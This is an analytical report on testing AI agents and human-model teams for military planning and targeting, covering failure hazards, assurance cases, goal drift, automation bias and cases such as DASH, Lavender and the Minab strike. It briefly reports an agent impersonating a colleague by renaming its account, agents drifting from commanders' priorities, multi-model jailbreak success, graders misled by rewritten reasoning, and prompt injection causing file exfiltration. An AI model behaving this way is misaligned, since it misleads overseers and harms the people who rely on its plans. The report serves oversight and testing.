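How long an agent should work before someone checks it depends partly on whether its risk of failure rises or falls during a run. Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that the risk is constant, which would give each agent a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent that completes half of the tasks that take a person eight hours would then complete 99% of tasks only if they take a person about seven minutes. Ord later concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on.

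Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the usual curve of success against task length can't establish this. If half of the tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per step and half carry 10%, the average risk is 5.5% at the first step. After 20 steps most runs of the hard tasks have failed, so the average among the surviving runs is only 2.2%, although no task has become safer. Repeated runs of the same tasks help to distinguish a real change in risk from this effect of mixing easy and hard tasks. When Zhao analysed such runs for five frontier models, the results pointed towards a rising risk, but they rest on assumptions that can't be verified from the data. Tasks whose difficulty doesn't match the time they take people could also explain the results. The corps can study its own planning task more directly by stopping the agent after 10, 25 and 50 steps on the same problem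 and checking its work each time.

### Inside failed runs

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read the full logs of 95 failed runs by six systems of cooperating agents and trace each failure to its origin. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it.

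They also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some files. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Grading only the result would have shown an unfinished task but not the renamed account.

Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, so their figures don't measure how often agents recover. The corps can measure this by inserting a correction during a run. At step 20 of a planning run, for example, it could add a new report that the bridge in the draft plan has collapsed. If the agent changes the plan in 60 of 100 runs, it recovers from that kind of error about 60% of the time.

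Testers should also check which component produced the final answer. In 26 of 58 failed runs in one collection, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued an answer that no agent had produced. Military plans that describe weapons and casualties could easily trigger such a filter.

### Seven properties of agents

Richard and colleagues examined whether established test methods work for agents. They screened 26 documents on testing AI and autonomous systems and extracted 240 practices, each a distinct test, measure or procedure. The practices cover eight subjects, including performance, security and teamwork with operators, and range from testing components to monitoring systems in service. For each practice, they identified the underlying assumptions about the system and assessed whether those still hold for an agent. They also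 interviewed about a dozen experts.

The corps's planning agent could have all seven of these properties. It has a persistent memory, so what it learned on Monday affects its work on Thursday. Its objectives are flexible, and when the enemy moves it may start working on defence before supply without anyone telling it to. It may gain access to more databases and tools after testing. Its actions are open-ended, because it devises its own steps towards a goal instead of choosing from a fixed list. It seeks out information, which makes part of its input depend on its own actions. Small random differences accumulate from step to step, so two runs with the same start can end in different plans. Finally, it delegates work on supply, strikes and intelligence collection to other agents in ordinary language and combines their replies.

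These properties weaken eight assumptions behind ordinary testing:

| What testers assume | What can go wrong with the planning agent |
|---|---|
| Behaviour falls into classes, so one case can stand for many | Two moves look alike but have very different consequences |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The agent picks its sources during the run |
| The connected systems stay the same | Someone adds a database or another agent after the test |
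| Repeated trials are independent and come from one stable process | Each step depends on the last, and memory may carry over between trials |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Memory alters the agent's behaviour while its version number stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities |
| Parts that work separately will work together | One agent's unpredictable output becomes another's input |
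| An operator can supervise the system | The operator doesn't know what the agent is doing or has no time to step in |

One of their scenarios illustrates the first row. An agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, one hour before the attack begins, which would leave the attackers exposed. Testers who sort actions by form would put both under "reassign one unit" and might try only the harmless one. If one reassignment in 200 is dangerous and the testers pick 20 at random, they have about a 10% chance of seeing a dangerous one. They could split the class by asking whether other units depend on the one that moves, but they have to think of that question before the test.

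Testers could also avoid classes by sampling complete runs at random, as in the calculation with 299 runs. This works only if the sampled runs resemble those in actual service, and that may not stay true.

In the warship scenario, each new watch inherits the agent's inferences mixed with its observations. A week of stored inferences can change what the agent reports, although nobody has altered the software. The configuration record still matches the tested system, so nothing prompts a new test. Freezing the memory would keep the system as tested but remove the continuity that the officers want.

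### Sound evidence and a broken argument

An assurance case is a structured justification for relying on a system. It consists of claims about what must be true of the system, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claims. Suppose the corps claims that fewer than 1% of the agent's plans contain a fault serious enough to rule them out. Its evidence is 299 faultless runs in March, each starting with an empty memory and the same 12 sources. The corps argues that these runs support the claim because the agent in the headquarters behaves like the agent in the test. By June, the agent in the headquarters has three months of notes, two more databases and a new partner agent. The March results are still correct for the agent as tested, but the corps can no longer assume that they apply to the agent in use.

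Richard and colleagues' central point is that completing every required test may still give a programme little reason to expect the same behaviour in the field. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) adds that AI tools may also select or summarise the evidence. If the corps had a model summarise its test logs, for example, it would also need to confirm that the summaries hadn't left out failures.

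A more careful claim would make the gap easier to see. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends naming the model version, tools, tasks, conditions, authority and acceptable risk in the main claim. The corps could write that this version of the agent proposes river crossings for up to three divisions with a serious fault in fewer than 1% of plans, when it uses these 12 sources, starts each problem with an empty memory and has no power to issue orders. It would then be clear that adding a database puts the agent outside the claim. The method in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) also doesn't carry evidence from one deployment to another, so a second corps with different sources could not simply reuse the March results.

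In their review, Richard and colleagues support their point with reasoning rather than experiments. Their documents were all public and came mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and they acknowledge that classified programmes or informal practice may already fill some gaps. They found their interviewees through personal contacts. Many of the newer methods they discuss are untested in military headquarters. They did not assess supervision by operators, because that requires research with human subjects and a stable baseline for the agent's behaviour. Nobody appears to have published a reply to the review yet.

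### A bounded envelope

Richard and colleagues conclude that public evidence can't support a broad claim such as "the planning agent is reliable". They propose ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support as methods mature. The most basic is that the agent is trustworthy in a stated role under stated conditions.

Testers can sample from the conditions defined in the mission envelope, which is similar to the list of roads, speeds and weather that developers specify a driverless car can handle. Suppose the corps's envelope for river crossings has six conditions, including the weather, the terrain and the age of the bridge data, and each has three possible values. There are then 3⁶ = 729 combinations, but eighteen well-chosen scenarios can cover every pair of values, such as a flood together with old bridge data. If the staff repeats each scenario, it can report which conditions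 it has covered and how often the agent failed in them.

Some failures may occur only when three conditions combine, and 18 scenarios could miss those. A battlefield is harder to describe in advance than a road, and an enemy will look for situations that the list leaves out. Testers should therefore include a few problems just outside the envelope, such as a crossing for four divisions, to see whether the agent stops or carries on as usual.

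### Correctness along the trajectory

An agent can reach an acceptable plan by a bad route. Suppose testers grade both the plan and the steps behind it in 100 runs (the numbers are invented):

| | Sound steps | Faulty steps |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable plan | 80 | 12 |
| Unacceptable plan | 3 | 5 |

Graders who look only at the plan would record 92 successes. In 12 of those runs, the agent relied on last year's bridge survey, and the bridges happened to be unchanged. If a bridge had collapsed since the survey, the agent could have sent tanks towards it by following the same steps.

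Checking every step of 299 runs by hand would take about 250 hours at one minute per step. Software can check some rules by searching the log for events in the right order. For example, the agent must open the latest load rating for every bridge on a route before recommending it. This kind of check works however the agent words its plan, even after the staff changes models.

It is harder to write a rule for whether the agent weighed two risks sensibly, so people have to judge a sample of runs. Another model could grade the rest, but Richard and colleagues cite research in which rewriting an agent's reasoning, without changing its actions, raised model graders' false-positive rates by up to 90%. They suggest using such graders to explore results and pick out runs for people to examine, not to certify a system. The corps could also show the grader only the agent's tool requests and their results,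 without the agent's explanations.

### Constraints enforced while the agent runs

For the most dangerous actions, the staff can put a rule checker between the agent and its tools. This is ordinary software that compares each request with written rules and blocks any violation before it takes effect. Unlike a simple permission, a rule can depend on the situation. For instance, a rule could bar a unit that is screening an attack from moving within two hours of the attack's start unless the operations officer approves. This rule would block the dangerous reassignment in the scenario but allow the maintenance unit to move.

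The planning agent can't issue orders, so its rules would mainly govern which plans it may send to the commander. The checker could reject any plan that uses a bridge without a load rating from the past 24 hours. To test the checker, the staff could send it 500 plans that break a rule and 500 that comply, then count how many of the first group it accepts and how many of the second it rejects. Some of the plans should have missing or misspelled data, since the checker can't protect a screening unit that the database wrongly lists as a reserve.

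Developers can sometimes prove mathematically that a set of rules has a desired property before anyone uses it. Each action then needs only a quick check against the rules. The proof requires a precisely stated property, such as "never send a plan with an expired bridge rating." An instruction like "follow the commander's intent" is too vague.

### Variation between runs

In another scenario from Richard and colleagues, two staffs give the same planning system the same problem and receive different plans at different times, though neither staff has made a mistake. Testers can't judge the system from either plan alone, but they can support the claim that the variation stays within measured limits.

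To measure how much an agent's behavior varies between runs, testers run one scenario repeatedly with the same model version, settings and starting memory, and the same tools. Suppose the agent recommends the northern crossing in 14 of 20 runs in March and in only 8 of 20 in June. An unchanged agent would produce a difference at least that large about 11% of the time, so 20 runs a month are too few to show whether the agent has changed. With 70 of 100 runs in March and 40 of 100 in June, the chance would be less than one in 10,000. The same problem affects published research. Richard and colleagues cite a study of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, which found that the reported effects of seven were smaller than the variation between runs.

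Variation between runs may be welcome if both crossings are sound, because it gives the commander a choice. It becomes dangerous when two divisions use the agent separately and each plans to take the same bridge at the same hour. Run time also matters, because a plan that usually takes 40 minutes but sometimes takes three hours may arrive too late for the decision.

### Memory and drifting objectives

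If the measured change is real, the staff can look for its cause by repeating the June test with the agent's March memory. If the agent goes back to recommending the northern crossing about 70% of the time, its newer notes probably caused the shift, and the staff can remove them in groups to find the ones responsible.

Testers should also check whether a correction reaches everything that depends on the error. They can plant a false load rating, let the agent build plans on it, then correct it and time how long it takes for every plan, summary and partner agent to use the right figure. If this takes two hours and the corps has one hour to decide, the correction comes too late.

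An agent's objective can also drift. Suppose the commander wants two divisions across the river by dawn with the artillery hidden. After many reports about delays, the agent starts to favour speed alone and moves the guns into the open. To an outside observer, this looks like a sensible response to changed priorities. Richard and colleagues cite experiments in which agents gradually departed from their goals under pressure or in long runs, but found no accepted test to distinguish drift from useful adaptation.

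The corps could test this with pairs of runs. In one run, the commander issues an order that puts speed first. In the other, the agent receives only the reports about delays. A sound agent should expose the guns only after the order, if at all. If it exposes them in 45 of 50 runs with the order and 20 of 50 without it, then in those 20 runs it is following something other than the commander's priorities. The pairs also measure how quickly the agent responds to a real change in priorities, which matters because an agent that never drifts may be ignoring new orders.

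### Several agents together

The remaining four claims concern groups of agents. A group can be unsafe even if each agent does well in tests on its own. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker who combined two models obtained unsafe output 43% of the time, although each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The experiment didn't involve a military planning system, but it is a reason to test agents together.

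For the planning agent, testers could change one unit's position in the supply agent's reply and watch which other agents repeat the error, flag it or correct it. If they log every message, they can trace a bad plan back to its source. They should also vary the software that coordinates the agents, since it can affect results about as much as the choice of model. Some behaviour appears only when the agents run together, and no method can identify all of it in advance, so the corps has to retest the whole group whenever it adds an agent.

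### Test guidance from defence ministries

Official guidance does not yet provide a complete method for such tests. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for operational testing of AI, which means testing it under realistic conditions. It requires testers to examine how a model interacts with other components and with people, and to look for emergent behaviour. But it excludes generative AI, which includes language models, until test procedures mature. The department does not appear to have published a newer version.

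The department also has guidebooks for testing during development: the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). The issuing office's web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, acknowledges that methods and tools for assessing AI are "still emerging".

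The UK Ministry of Defence's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, updated in January 2026, moves from a single acceptance test to testing throughout a system's life, partly because some systems may need updates within minutes or hours. That suits agents better, but the guidance has no procedures specific to them. In April, security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand advised organisations to introduce agents gradually and keep assessing them, according to *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026).

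*Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) reported in March that the Pentagon and the US intelligence director's office were also seeking common software for testing AI models. The software should simulate damaged networks, run automated attacks and work with any vendor's model. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* reports that it must also support tests of agents and continuous monitoring. These are requirements for a future product and don't show that anyone can yet run such tests well.

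Some evidence will come only once a system is in use, and projects may not be ready to collect it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, some at an early stage. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

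Army Cyber Command is introducing agents gradually. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* reports that the command's staff review the agents' work every day, retrain them when necessary, and decide task by task what an agent might do alone. The commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that all of the work still had a human in the loop. He gave no error rates and did not say how well an agent must perform before it may work unchecked.

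## Testing the operator and the model together

The tests described so far measure what a model or an agent produces. In a headquarters, an operator decides how to use that output, and can misuse a good one or correct a bad one. Shoker and Dorsey therefore want evaluators of targeting software to test the model together with its data and interface, the operators, the command structure and the pace of work.

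Suppose the corps's analysts sort 100 captured reports by whether each contains a warning of an attack. The numbers are invented. Without a model, the analysts sort 90 correctly. On its own, Model E sorts 85 correctly, but its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones, so the analysts accept nearly all of them. Model F sorts 70 correctly on its own, but most of its errors come from bad scans, which the analysts have learned to recognise.

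| | Model alone | Model's errors caught | Correct advice rejected | Analysts with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 85 | 3 of 15 | 1 of 85 | 87 |
| Model F | 70 | 27 of 30 | 2 of 70 | 95 |

With Model E, the analysts do worse than they would with no model at all. With the much weaker Model F, they do better. In symbols,

joint accuracy = a × (1 − r) + (1 − a) × c

where a is the model's accuracy, r is the share of its correct advice that operators reject, and c is the share of its wrong advice that they catch and put right. Testing the model alone measures only a.

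### What to measure

Testers should compare joint accuracy with the accuracy of the operators alone and of the model alone. If the team does better than the operators alone but worse than the model alone, the operators are probably overruling good advice. The values of r and c help explain the result. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for accepting a machine's output without enough checking, and "algorithm aversion" for rejecting good output.

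Automation bias takes two forms, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) explain in *What is Human in Judgment?* People make an error of commission when they act on wrong advice, and an error of omission when they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. A test of intelligence summaries therefore needs to include some summaries that contain a false warning and some that omit a real one.

Testers should time each decision from when the task arrives to when the operator gives a final answer, including any checking. To measure workload, they can ask operators to rate their effort, or give them a simple second job, such as answering radio calls, and count the calls they miss. Operators who stay accurate for an hour only by working as hard as they can will probably not stay accurate through a 12-hour shift.

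Each analyst should do some cases with the model and some without, in varying order, so that testers don't mistake the effect of practice for a benefit of the model. Testers also need to plant errors, because the model may make too few on its own to show how often analysts catch them. If the model is wrong in 2% of cases, 500 cases contain only about ten errors. If analysts catch eight of them, that result is compatible with a true catch rate from 44% to 97%. If they catch 80 of 100 planted errors, the range narrows to about 71–87%.

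Analysts who find a planted error in every third case will become more suspicious than they would be in service. If only 5% of cases contain planted errors, a test with 100 errors requires 2,000 cases. At 40 minutes for each case, that would take 12 analysts almost three working weeks.

The staff should repeat the test when the model improves, because operators may miss more of its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more errors of automation bias with an aid that was consistently accurate. Suppose a new version cuts the model's error rate from 10% to 5%, but operators relax and catch only 50% of its errors instead of 80%. The share of all answers that are wrong and go uncaught rises from 2% to 2.5%.

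### Trust in each task

An officer who is asked "How much do you trust the model?" has to give one answer for eight tasks. Testers learn more by recording what officers accept in each task, as in this invented example:

| Task | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about regulations | 96% | 10% |
| Supply forecasts | 70% | 15% |
| Courses of action | 95% | 75% |

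The officers handle questions about regulations well because they can read the rule themselves. They are too suspicious of the forecasts, and seeing the forecasting system's record might help. They accept most courses of action, good or bad. Telling them to trust the model more or less in general would not fix this.

Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversees the US Air Force's battle-management programmes, thinks limiting AI to narrow uses helps people notice mistakes because operators still have a fairly good sense of what the result should look like (*Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). With a general-purpose model, an operator can switch, without changing screens, from a task where that sense is strong to one where it is weak.

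### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared people with and without AI tools in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each sprint, programmers spend about two weeks working beside battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The programmers write software for one step of the battle managers' job. In 2025 they built custom tools for each sprint, so the results are weak evidence about a commercial model used as sold.

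In the first sprint, in April 2025, the tools helped battle managers decide which actions were possible and permitted against something they had detected. The crews worked through one scenario unaided, then similar ones with the tools. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that the average decision time fell sevenfold and that the software's error rate was on par with people's. Because the unaided run came first, practice may explain some of the gain in speed.

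For the DASH 2 wargame in July 2025, six companies and an Air Force team wrote tools that matched weapons to targets. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that the tools ranked the available weapons and often gave reasons. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the tools made recommendations in less than ten seconds, that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that the tools' accuracy was on par with people's. A single correction would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

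Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 options per problem. At one minute each, a battle manager would need five hours to read the options for one problem. People would look only at the top few, so the quality of the ranking matters much more than the number of options. The published results don't include how many of the top three options would have worked, or how often a better one was ranked lower.

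The gain in speed depends on what is compared. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiments, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster than people. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the same team, compared eight seconds for the machines with 16 minutes for the people, a 120-fold difference. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) also counts the plans produced, ten by the software and three by the people, and puts the gain at 400 times. None of these figures clearly includes the time a person needs to check the plans.

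The general said that not all of the plans would have worked, and that the errors were subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. To catch that error, a battle manager has to know both the forecast and how the weapon finds its target.

In DASH 3, in September 2025, the task was to produce whole courses of action. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans met that standard, as Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The Air Force evaluated the plans itself and doesn't appear to have published its criteria, named the judges or said whether they knew which plans came from software.

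The comparison also favoured the software in several ways. The 97% figure is for the best of several tools, while the 48% appears to cover the human crews as a group. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Ohlund said the organisers had deliberately put the crews under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background documents, which the crews sometimes forgot or misremembered under pressure. The company with the best tool had cleaned up all the data for its software beforehand.

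The simulation also couldn't fully represent weather, so the organisers introduced closed airfields and delays by hand. This made the experiment less likely to expose the kind of error found in DASH 2. Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant output), but he said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

Even a fair comparison of 97% with 48% would not show how well people and software perform together, because it tests each alone. Suppose a crew reviewed 100 of the best tool's plans, rejected a tenth of the 97 good ones and replaced them with its own. If 48% of the crew's plans worked, as in the experiment, the crew would replace about five good plans with bad ones. Catching and replacing all three of the tool's bad plans would gain back only one or two. Reviewers improve the result only if they can tell which plans are bad and replace them with better ones.

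The Air Force has continued the series, and in May 2026 it linked three tools into one workflow. A battle manager said his team could complete five or six taskings in the time it had needed for one, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that researchers collected workload data in DASH 2 and studied human factors again in July 2026. The published accounts give no workload figures for either sprint and no accuracy figures for the 2026 events.

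### Experiments on over-trust

Kahn and colleagues tested for automation bias more directly. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right or wrong.

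Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. In the rounds with wrong advice, the predicted rates were about 8% and 18%, adjusted for differences such as age and skill. The cadets' training may have helped, but the comparison can't prove it, because they took the test in 2025, three years after the public, and were better at identifying aircraft from the start, with 77% correct in practice against 52%.

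The cadets also scored about the same as the public on a questionnaire about trust in AI (0.61 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), although they followed wrong advice less than half as often. A staff that relied on questionnaires would have missed this difference in behavior.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that people ignore good advice far more often than they follow bad advice. The advice was correct in only about half of the rounds, so if the 44.4% is a share of all rounds, cadets failed to switch in almost nine out of ten rounds with correct advice. The conclusion is doubtful because many of them had presumably already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

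*Black Box Warfare* (2026) comes closer to real targeting. According to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a targeting tool in two experiments. They were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the tool, especially when the strike would do a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information closed the gap. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that he and his fellow researchers found no evidence of automation bias, but he calls it a single study with clear limitations. Willingness to approve also doesn't measure accuracy, since people who approve fewer of a tool's recommendations may be turning down wrong targets, correct ones or both.

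In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues describe an Australian experiment in which trainee officers watched video clips of a person producing either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a phone, and decided whether to shoot. An on-screen AI label was correct, wrong or absent. The labels had no significant effect on the decisions of 54 trainees who saw clear clips, or of 27 others who saw blurred ones. The trainees mostly relied on their own eyes and remained confident even when they were wrong. The second group was small enough that a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected.

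*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests why results differ so much. Many studies that found automation bias used paid online workers who knew nothing about the task and had no stake in it. The evidence was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks that matched their real work. This is encouraging for a headquarters, but its experts also work at night, under pressure and on many tasks, some outside their expertise. The corps therefore has to test its own analysts at the pace it expects in war.

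### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had mistaken the aircraft for enemy missiles, and the crews, who had very little time, accepted its classification. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* lists these shootdowns among the most tragic military cases in which automation bias was implicated. Automation bias was not the only cause, since the Tornado's identification equipment also appears to have failed.

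Rejecting a system's correct output can be just as deadly as following a wrong one. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. An order to trust the machine less might have saved the Tornado but would not have helped the airliner. An air-defence test therefore has to count both how often crews hold fire when the system is wrong and how often they follow it when it is right.

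### Lavender

Lavender is an Israeli system that predicts how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group. Many writers cite it as an example of people approving whatever a machine proposes. According to CIGI's *AI at War*, an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call found that Lavender had identified about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, that approvals often took less than 20 seconds, and that about 10% of the identifications were wrong. If that error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

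The Israeli military has disputed this account and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Kahn and colleagues also think the first reports of decisions made within seconds were probably incorrect. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, they attribute the results to the confidence level commanders had chosen to accept. The NZ Herald reports that several Israeli intelligence officers worried that the machine-learning technology hid flaws, and that reports to senior leaders didn't show how the intelligence had been derived.

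These explanations call for different remedies. If operators skip checks because they trust the score, training and a minimum checking time could help. If commanders set a low score threshold, operators can follow every rule and still approve many wrong targets, so a test of the team has to include that threshold. Lavender is a narrow scoring system, so it provides no direct evidence about operators who work with a language model.

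### The Minab school strike

At least 123 of the people killed at the school in Minab were children. Accounts of AI's part in the strike have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and attributed it to people (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation were describing a series of smaller failures: outdated intelligence, too little time to finalise targets, cuts in civilian-protection staff and overreliance on AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to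 the main targeting database.

Maven did in minutes much of the target-list preparation that had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, and nobody from the teams responsible for reducing civilian harm reviewed the site, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

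If the officials are right, the staff made an error of omission by treating the lack of a warning as a sign that the record was current. That claim concerns how people relied on the software and does not imply that the software chose the school. The New Indian Express notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on the attack independently, and the accounts don't attribute the mistake to a language model. The accounts come from anonymous officials, and the Pentagon does not appear to have released its report, so how much each failure mattered remains uncertain.

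### Minutes per target

We can quantify the officials' complaint about time. The Iran campaign opened with roughly 1,000 targets in a day, and Kane and Chaudhry cite a book on Project Maven for a pace of 5,000 a day. If 20 reviewers were on duty at every hour of the day, they would have 20 × 24 × 60 = 28,800 minutes in total.

| Targets a day | Time for one review of each | Time per review if two people check each target | Reviewers on duty for one 40-minute review of each |
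|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28.8 minutes | 14.4 minutes | 28 |
| 5,000 | 5.8 minutes | 2.9 minutes | 139 |

Keeping 20 people on duty takes at least 60 people in eight-hour shifts, and these averages leave no time for breaks or meetings. A commander who wants 5,000 targets a day, each given the corps's 40-minute check, would need 139 reviewers on duty, or more than 400 people across three shifts.

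The calculation does not show how long anyone spent on a target in Iran, because the number of reviewers is not public and staff may have examined many of the targets months before the war. Some targets, such as a radar in open desert, need only a few minutes of review, while a building in a town may need hours. More time also doesn't help if the reviewers' only record is wrong. A reviewer with 29 minutes and only the outdated database could still have mistaken the Minab school for part of a military base.

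Even if operators reviewed every target perfectly, armies would still have to decide how many to attack. Shereshevsky points out that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them, and that limited staff capacity has helped limit how many attacks armies carry out. In his illustration, people find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system finds 50 a day. His argument is theoretical, but it identifies a possible harm from more attacks that no measure of joint accuracy would show.

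### Training and interfaces that help

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. A targeting screen could, for example, show the date of the latest satellite image beside each target and keep the approval button locked until the analyst has opened the image. The corps should check that analysts look at the image, since people can learn to click through any window.

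Explanations have a more mixed record. They made the Israeli participants less reluctant to use the tool's recommendations, but Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Suppose an explanation raises the share of correct advice that analysts accept from 80% to 90%, but also raises the share of wrong advice they accept from 20% to 40%. For yes-or-no decisions, the formula gives these results:

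| Model's accuracy on the task | Joint accuracy without explanations | Joint accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 87% |
| 60% | 80% | 78% |

An explanation that helps on one task can do harm on another, so the staff should test it on each task before switching it on everywhere.

Operators can also benefit from knowing how well a system has done in tests. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. The descriptions were unrelated to whether the advice was correct, so paying attention to them did not help the cadets. The corps could make such labels informative by showing on screen the model's measured error rate for the task.

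An hour's introduction to AI could make some officers trust it more than they should. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 9,000 adults, which found that automation bias follows a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. Experience doesn't reliably protect people either. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes a study in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI's recommendation, and another in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones. The corps should test everyone after the course, including senior officers, instead of just recording attendance.

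After the Minab strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Zee News, citing a person familiar with the matter, reports that the tools have found some anomalies. The number they miss is not public, and staff may stop looking for problems that the tools don't flag.

The corps could measure this by hiding 40 outdated records in a practice target list. Suppose analysts working without the tool find 24 of them. With a tool that flags 30, they confirm 29 but find only two of the other ten, for a total of 31. If the tool flags only 20, they might confirm 19 and find four of the other 20, for a total of 23, one fewer than without the tool.

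## Authorising, updating and monitoring the model in service

Vendors replace their frontier models every few months, so the corps must repeatedly decide whether its test evidence is still good enough. It must also notice when a model in service no longer matches that evidence.

### Two approvals

A model needs two approvals before the corps can use it for a task. One is security accreditation, which the US government calls an authority to operate. Reviewers check whether the software could leak data, let in an intruder or harm other systems, and the official responsible for the network decides whether it may run there. The other approval is based on a capability evaluation, which measures how well the model does the task, under what conditions, and in what ways it fails. The person responsible for the task decides whether the results are good enough.

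Passing a security review is almost no evidence that a model will pass a review of its task performance, and vice versa. A model can translate very well and still send every document to a server outside the network, or leak nothing and still omit one warning in five from its summaries. The models on GenAI.mil have Impact Level 5 clearance, which indicates what data a clerk may enter but not how well the models draft an order.

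Both reviews can miss some failures. If a sentence planted in a captured document makes an agent email files to an enemy, the network has a security problem and the agent has failed at its task. Security reviewers and the task's testers may each assume that the other group has tried such attacks, so the corps should name one team to run this test.

Security reviewers usually examine a fixed configuration, which is often out of date before they finish. To speed up accreditation, Kane and Chaudhry would make it provisional by default for models that change often. They would not relax capability evaluation, which would remain an independent check. Provisional accreditation is a reasonable risk for a translation assistant that can read only one folder and cannot send anything. It is riskier for an agent with access to a dozen databases, because an undiscovered flaw could expose them all.

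### Thirty days against eighteen months

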